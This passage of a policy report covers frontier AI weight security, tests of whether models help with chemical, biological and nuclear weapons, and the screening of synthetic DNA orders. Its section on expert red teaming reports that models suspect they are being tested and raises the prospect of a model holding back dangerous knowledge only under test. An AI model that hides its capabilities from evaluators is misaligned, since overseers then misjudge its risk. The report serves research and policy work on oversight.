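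The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's definitions reflect this doubt, since a system at the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but one could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It described its lists of measures as information for security teams, not a complete standard.

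### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic's frontier safety framework used to specify which attackers to protect against. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This scope resembles that of SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

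On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard by amending a footnote. The original had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and a skilled employee is much harder to stop than a careless one.

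Version 3.0 of the framework, released in February 2026, turned security into a set of published goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the penalty Anthropic states for missing these goals is that it would "reflect poorly" on the company. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's explanation, cites RAND's finding on SL5 as a reason for the change, saying that Anthropic could not reach state-level security alone.

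Anthropic's current goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It expects its measures to keep meeting that goal but does not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Protection against "most attackers" is also a weak assurance for national security, because a company could stop 999 attackers in 1,000 and still lose its model to a capable state.

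Some other developers have committed to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and some have made no public commitment on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

No developer appears to have published an outside assessment of its security against RAND's levels. RAND warned that judging whether a real system meets such requirements is difficult and even controversial. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't provide such an assessment, because they will test each developer against its own framework.

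Congress has little more information. In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI what they knew about attempts to steal their model weights and how they guarded against them. Alper's Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, quotes him as saying that no country's security had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

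### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a company could follow. Its first draft is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

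The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, and lists what SL5 would add or change. The main elements are:

- a network with no connection to the outside world
- "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run
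- rooms and equipment racks that block electromagnetic signals
- two authorised people present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive areas
- AI chips that keep data encrypted except while computing with it.

The first version concentrates on measures that take years, such as securing buildings and chips. Chip designers have to plan security features before they finish a design, and commercial chips still fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a tamper-proof "secure weight module", a sealed unit that would store the weights and do all the computing, so the weights would never have to leave it.

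The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, because a state that stole the company's model could use it to build better ones. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, so the task force's target may be too late.

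The draft is much more specific than ISO/IEC 27001, but it is just as voluntary. The developer decides which of its models need SL5 protection, and its own chief security officer or site manager approves the facilities. For rooms that hold classified US information, the government gives that approval. If nobody outside the company checks, outsiders will have little more reason to trust a claim to have reached SL5 than a claim to have good security.

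### What only governments can supply

RAND expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Money alone cannot replace that help.

The first is threat intelligence. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans from public cases will therefore underestimate its attackers, and only agencies that track foreign hackers can correct the estimate.

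Personnel vetting has a similar problem, because a company can lawfully consult only private-sector sources. The draft standard has employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form for US security clearances, and adds interviews for the most sensitive jobs. But a company might still confirm that an applicant worked in Singapore for three years without finding out that he met an intelligence officer there. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether developers need classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

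Counter-intelligence is the work of finding and disrupting foreign spies. An employer can monitor its own computers and suspend a suspect's access, but it cannot arrest foreign agents or tap their phones.

Hardened facilities are the easiest of the four for a company to provide on its own. The draft borrows from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, and a developer can pay a builder to follow those rules. The government's experience still helps, though, and a company can't defend a data centre against an armed attack by another state.

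*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, argues for a national effort. Government help would also give the government influence over developers. If a federal agency decided who could work with the weights, it could delay a project by delaying clearances. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it an obvious reason to be wary. Foreign researchers would also have reason to worry, since American clearances normally require citizenship.

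### The cost in speed and openness

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research and collaboration. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

Under the draft standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program would first have to pass testing and receive a signature. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange large updates on encrypted disks. The draft speculatively suggests one exchange a day. At that rate, a training run that needed 1,000 exchanges would take almost three years.

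Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was sceptical about isolated networks within the next one to two years, and postponed the project in favour of more ordinary improvements. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much working on such networks would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

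Putting ordinary improvements first is sensible, since a sealed room is of little use if a second copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server. RAND also recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next, except that a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start early on the slow measures. Anthropic appears to be such a company, judging by its own forecast for 2027.

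Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Scientists who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights, so under the draft they would work inside an enclave. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators deeper access to its models, which helps catch other dangers, but each evaluator is one more person to vet. The company also withholds parts of its security roadmap from the public to avoid helping attackers.

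### Claims of theft by China

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" theft from American developers. The accusation concerned distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another and doesn't require the weights. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported the agencies' claim that the companies used networks of intermediaries to get around access restrictions. China's embassy rejected the accusation as an attack on the country's progress.

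The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which alleged that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Account records can be good evidence of large-scale copying, but Anthropic is an interested party and outsiders cannot inspect the records. The figures also do not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. The agencies made a much stronger claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

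Distillation is also less dangerous than weight theft in one respect. The copying company sees only the original model's answers, so a filter that blocks advice on pathogens also keeps that advice out of the new model's training data. But the new model might still learn general biology skills, without the original's safeguards. Securing the weights would not prevent this. Limits on suspicious accounts help, but Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

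There is much less evidence of actual weight theft. Alper reports that few cases are known, and Khanna warns in letters of what China could do but does not allege that it has done so. Google reported in September that hackers increasingly targeted AI models and source code, which does not necessarily mean they stole any. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Its examples were from Meta and Mistral, and it did not attribute either leak to a state.

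A lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the most advanced intruders often go undetected for years, and a state that had copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret.

States can also steal the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to these methods and lists 44 ways to obtain them. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from remembering the simpler methods and explaining them in a short conversation.

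### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. The security levels do not apply to such a model, however dangerous it is, and ISO/IEC 27001 certification does not prevent a developer from publishing its weights.

The availability of open models also limits what security can achieve for closed models. Suppose a closed model raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 10 to 25 per cent, and the best open model raises it to 22 per cent. Perfect protection of the closed model would deny an attacker only 3 of the 15 percentage points. If the open model raised the chance to only 12 per cent, protection would deny the attacker 13 points.

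Closed models are more capable on average than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so their weights are worth protecting. But protecting them does less to prevent misuse as open models catch up. A weight security standard cannot change that, because it applies only after a developer has decided to keep the weights secret. RAND recommends basing that decision on whether the model's risks justify controlling access, which requires testing for those risks before the weights are public.

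## Testing whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

A developer needs to know how much a model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon before deciding whether to publish its weights or how closely to guard them. A standard on CBRN misuse needs the same measurement. Evaluators can ask the model questions, have experts probe it, or test how much it helps volunteers with laboratory work. Laboratory trials come closest to the real risk, but the largest so far was too small to measure it well.

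### Knowledge questions

The simplest test is multiple choice. WMDP-Chem, a public set of chemistry questions written by experts and checked by other experts, is a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, gives scores from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent for the models it compares. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. If a model guesses at random on the questions it cannot answer, these scores correspond to answering about 45 and 71 per cent of the questions without guessing.

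The evaluators recorded whichever of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. This can detect knowledge that a model would refuse to share, but the developer acknowledges that it does not show whether the model would give dangerous help in a conversation. The questions are public, so they may also have been in some models' training data.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with CAISSI, avoids that last problem because its questions are not public. Its 600 questions resemble ordinary chemistry queries whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models. FedScoop reported that they were typically right about half the time and that the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models mostly answered even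 when they identified the information as open to misuse. The researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

DualChem has 600 questions, so chance moves a score near 50 per cent by only about 4 points either way, and the test can compare models fairly precisely. Scale's research lead also wants to know how much uplift a novice could get, but the test cannot measure this because no novices take part. A model would get the same score whether a novice wasted a month on its wrong answer or noticed the mistake and asked again.

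*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did include human participants. Novices with access to models were about 4.2 times as accurate on biology questions as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9), and did better than experts on three of four benchmarks. This is uplift in the proper sense, but only on tasks people can do at a desk. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test somewhat closer to the laboratory, with 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments that someone else has already done.

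### Expert red teaming

Experts working with a model can follow up on promising answers, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Anthropic had specialists work with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, on two scenarios that were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. One concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

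These findings are useful, but the main comparison is with what participants and graders think would have happened without the model, which people often judge poorly. The result also depends on who takes part, since a more skilful team might get more out of the same model.

Evaluations by human experts are often slow and costly, so RAND has tried automating the grading. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes using software to grade models' answers and written laboratory protocols. However, a protocol that earns full marks may still fail when a beginner follows it.

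Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic accepts that this makes the models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model held back dangerous knowledge only when it suspected a test, the results would understate the risk it posed.

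### The randomised trial

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use that ability to get results in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to test this.

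The study's 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. In the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The virus they made was harmless. The models' safety filters were off, as they often are in CAISSI's tests.

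The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, against five (6.6 per cent) without. The difference could easily be chance. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models lowering the rate from 6.6 to about 1.6 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent.

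Other results favoured the people with models. In growing cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the interval includes no effect. It is still probably the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 models could help a novice in the laboratory, and it suggests a modest benefit.

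A standard could copy the trial's precautions. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, was one of two funders but had no authority over the design. The trial left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as setting up a laboratory and buying materials, including getting past any screening of DNA orders.

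### How many volunteers a limit requires

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The tasks turned out to be much harder. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

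A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036, or about 350.

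| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 18% | about 110 |
| 6% | 12% | about 350 |
| 6% | 9% | about 1,200 |

A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would therefore probably miss a model that doubled the number of successful novices. A trial with 700 people over eight weeks would cost far more, and a company could hardly run one for every release.

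The same arithmetic applies to any numerical limit on uplift. In the ISO/IEC 42001 example, one developer had a limit of 10 percentage points and measured an uplift of 4. Suppose the success rates were 10 and 14 per cent, with 75 people in each group. The margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so the true uplift could be as high as 14 points, and the trial would not show that the model is within the limit. The developer would need about 225 people per group to bring that upper figure down to 10 points.

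A standard could require the upper end of the interval, not just the estimate, to be below the limit. A small, inconclusive trial would then count against the developer, whereas now it can be accepted as reassurance.

### What the transcripts revealed

Some readers of the trial concluded that AI cannot replace practical skill gained from experience. The participants gave this view some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested that conclusion using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

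The first step in the DNA task was to choose the right materials and method, which needed no practical skill. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the model group used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The original analysis made bench work look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at only 21 per cent. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials.

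The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the people who followed it might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more able to begin with. So the 41 per cent figure may be too optimistic for novices in general.

The distinction matters for predicting how much newer models will help. A better model would do little about poor manual skill, but it can correct wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published, so regulators who cite the reassuring result are relying on evidence about models that developers have since replaced several times.

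The analysis also suggests a cheaper routine for developers. They could run a large trial every couple of years and identify the points where wrong advice held people back. Between trials, they could test each new model only on those points, and run another full trial if it gets them right.

### The nuclear classifier

A company can hire virologists to judge a model's answers about biological weapons, but much of the knowledge needed to judge its answers about nuclear weapons is classified. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency began red teaming Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

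After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

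Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so it generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier. In the reported results, it caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

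The result on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. The three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, so if the total was just over 300, only about 80 were harmless. No false alarms in 80 prompts is consistent with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. Even a much lower rate would cause many false alarms, because most conversations about nuclear matters are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million such conversations are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one in a hundred flagged conversations would be worrying.

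The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic used it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Neither result shows how well it would work against someone who deliberately avoided the signs on the list.

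Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers in partnership with the NNSA. Nothing requires them to build one, or to match Anthropic's detection rate if they do. A standard could set a minimum rate and have the NNSA hold a common set of test prompts. That would measure how well a company's classifier works, but not how much its model knows about nuclear weapons.

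### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and neither covers nuclear weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July. Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either, according to its card.

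The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made a similar distinction. "High" meant meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, while "critical" included enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new one. Similarly worded thresholds may still differ, because each company chooses its own tests and decides what counts as meaningful.

A trial with novices could inform a decision about CB-1 but is of little use for CB-2, where the likely attacker is a trained scientist. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. No responsible researcher would run a trial in which scientists try to invent a weapon, so the evidence for CB-2 has to come from exercises like the one with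 bacteriophages.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but reasonably objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. A reader who learns that the model saved experts about 15 working days cannot tell whether saving 30 days, or a feasibility score of 6, would have crossed the threshold. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

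No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed these findings. The Mythos 5 card cites METR's tests to support a conclusion about automated AI research, not about weapons. Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Their tests may have covered biology, but the only public basis for placing the model below CB-2 is the company's own statement.

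The finding determines the safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, while vetted organisations can use Mythos. An evaluator has to check these safeguards separately from the model's knowledge, and in every place where people use the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters did not run during 11 months of exchanges with contractors. A test of the public chatbot would not have revealed this. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

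### A public method and secret questions

A standard can state a numerical limit without helping an attacker. For example, "no more than 10 percentage points above an internet search" contains no information about weapons. Describing the tasks is dangerous, however. If a standard listed the steps of making a weapon at which a model must fail, an attacker could learn which steps experts consider hardest. Separate scores for each step would then show which model to ask about which problem. The NNSA's list has a similar weakness, because anyone who obtained it would know what to avoid writing.

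One solution is to divide the standard into layers. The public layer would contain the method:

- what kind of person the test represents, and what that person can use without the model
- whether the safeguards are on or off
- how large the margin of error may be, and how it counts towards the decision
- which changes to a model require a new test.

None of this is hazardous, and any statistician could criticise it. A government institute or a few vetted laboratories would keep the test questions, laboratory tasks and correct answers in a restricted layer. They would publish the overall result and its margin of error but not the score for each step. The limit could also be public, and a legislature could set it without knowing the questions.

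Keeping test questions secret takes effort. Suppose the institute has 1,000 questions and draws 200 at random for each test. A developer that recorded all 200 on its own servers could train its next model on them, and about 40 would come up again in the next draw. The institute could retire every question after use, but it would run out after five tests unless experts kept writing more. Testing on government computers that the developer cannot monitor would make the supply last longer, and CAISSI's agreements already allow for classified environments.

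Outsiders would also need a reason to trust a test they cannot see. Two laboratories could test the same model with different draws of questions and publish both results. Scores of 45 and 48 per cent would make the method seem reliable, while scores of 30 and 60 would show that something was wrong. But the laboratories could agree and still be asking questions that have little to do with making a weapon. To catch that, a second team needs access to the restricted material. SecureBio and RAND found the wrong choices hidden in the 2025 trial only because they could read the transcripts and notebooks.

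The layered approach would be easiest to apply to nuclear weapons, where one agency, the NNSA, has both the knowledge and the authority to decide who may see it. Biology has no equivalent agency. Much of the relevant knowledge is in scientific journals, and the people who can judge it work in universities, companies and several government departments. Someone would have to decide who among them could write the test questions and who could see the answers, and a voluntary standards committee has no power to vet them.

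## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The 2025 laboratory trial did not test whether novices could buy what they needed on the open market. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence might have to order synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can screen orders and refuse to sell. Screening works the same way whether the buyer's plan came from a chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook, so it does not depend on how well an AI developer has tested or guarded its models.

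### How a supplier checks an order

A DNA sequence is a string of chemical units called nucleotides, which scientists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A customer, usually a laboratory, sends the supplier the letters over the internet and receives the molecule by post. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares screening to a security check on both the sequence and the customer. It works roughly like this:

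1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A stretch of DNA linked to one of them is called a "sequence of concern".
2. If the software finds a match, a trained employee examines it. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether he or she has a legitimate use for the sequence.
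4. The supplier fills, delays or rejects the order.

Suppose a vaccine researcher orders part of a gene from a regulated virus. Screening software flags the order, and an employee confirms the match. Her university vouches for her and her project, so the supplier ships the DNA a few days late. If a stranger with no affiliation or explanation ordered the same sequence, the supplier should refuse and tell the authorities. A compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) lists an FBI hotline for such reports.

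Suppliers and the US government have disagreed about how to judge a match. The government's first guidance, in 2010, used "best match", a fixed rule that decides whether an order is a hit based on the closest known sequence. The industry's association preferred "top homology", in which a person reads the whole list of similar sequences, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. A fixed rule is easier to apply consistently, because two experts may treat the same order differently. But the single closest match can mislead, and an expert reading the whole list may notice more.

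Expert time is also expensive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told the broadcaster KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Suppose a supplier gets 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and each flagged order takes an hour of an expert's time at $100. The reviews cost $100,000 a year, or $1 per order, so a competitor that skips them can charge less. That $1 is 0.5 per cent of the price if the average order costs $200, but 5 per cent if it costs $20.

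### From an industry protocol to a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as good. In the mid-2000s private organisations wrote the first screening software, which suppliers could use voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

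The industry's own standard is the Harmonized Screening Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of suppliers. The protocol's second version dates from 2017. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, had made an early case for this kind of self-regulation, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. It also called for government policy to reinforce the industry's guidelines, which were not well coordinated.

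The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) was the first federal guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders. It was voluntary and concentrated on pathogens and toxins that the United States already regulated. Critics pointed out that customers more often ordered shorter pieces of DNA, which the guidance did not cover.

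ISO added an international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, on the production and quality control of synthesised genes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists it alongside the industry protocol. The ISO standard is voluntary, but it can help suppliers in countries that have no screening policy.

In the United States, screening became a requirement through research grants. Gronvall had argued in 2019 that all federally funded researchers should have to buy from companies that follow the guidelines, so that screening would become a commercial advantage. The White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden's executive order on AI had called for, adopted this approach. Agencies that fund the life sciences would require grant recipients to buy only from compliant suppliers. Suppliers declared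 their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is a short statement that the company "self-attests" to complying.

Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed without any sign of a new text. Under the old framework, suppliers were still due to start screening on 13 October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

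### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and organisations they pass the money to, must buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and the related molecule RNA) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main provisions. The table's figures for 2024 come from the Johns Hopkins guide already mentioned and a later guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

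| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences to check | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order, at first | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Software | The supplier's choice, tested against NIST standards where available | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Evidence that the supplier complies | Its own declaration | Certification, with NIST testing suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Controls on their sale | Controls on sale and on each use |
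| Records | Kept for at least three years by makers of benchtop machines | Kept for at least eight years by suppliers |

Benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, so a check at the supplier's factory does not help. Under the new policy, the machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it. It may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions NIST has verified.

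NIST also has to write the standards for screening orders and verifying customers, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that identifies them. It will red-team screeners and suppliers by trying to get problematic orders past them. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures for reporting.

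The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, so the policy will be fully in force in October 2027. A grant recipient that violates it can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

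This policy leaves much less to the company's judgment than the standards for frontier AI do, because a DNA supplier will have to use a verified screener and a government list. One reason for the difference is that screening is a narrower task. A screener has to decide whether a particular sequence should raise concern, while an AI evaluator has to estimate what thousands of different people could do with a model's answers.

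The government could have left the checking to private assessors. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) proposed a market for independent conformity assessment, and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium also favoured outside assessment of suppliers in its advice to the White House (EBRC, 2025). The policy lets private companies develop the screeners, but NIST tests their work. This avoids the problem in the state AI laws, which let developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it also makes the system depend heavily on one agency.

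### AI-redesigned proteins

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it can miss a sequence that has been changed but still does the same thing. AI tools that design proteins made this weakness more worrying, because the proteins they design may work much like the original even though the DNA sequence is different.

In October 2025 a study in *Science* tested screening software on proteins that AI had redesigned. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some of the sequences got past the software. The screening companies wrote and sent out fixes before the paper appeared, so they must have learned of the flaw before the public did, as browser makers usually do when a security researcher finds one. By the time anyone could read the paper and try to exploit the gap, suppliers with up-to-date software had already narrowed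 it.

The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, so the size of the gap in screening is uncertain. If software missed 200 of 1,000 redesigned sequences, for example, it would have missed ten threats if one in 20 of those worked like the original protein, and 100 if half did. Only laboratory tests could show how many would work, but those tests could mean making the harmful proteins. A computer-only study is a sensible compromise, as long as readers do not assume that every missed sequence is dangerous.

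A successful fix shows only that the updated software recognises the kinds of changes the researchers tried, and a later design tool may make different ones. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that AI agents may already have made many screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated further. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, and Alexanian previously helped build a free screening tool, so they know the subject well but have a stake in more work on it.

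Under the new policy, NIST is to maintain the list and algorithm, which it could update more often than the policy itself, whose text requires a review only every four years. Updates protect people only once suppliers install them. Somebody has to pay for the updates and check that suppliers use them, and NIST's red teaming could include that check.

### The weakest supplier

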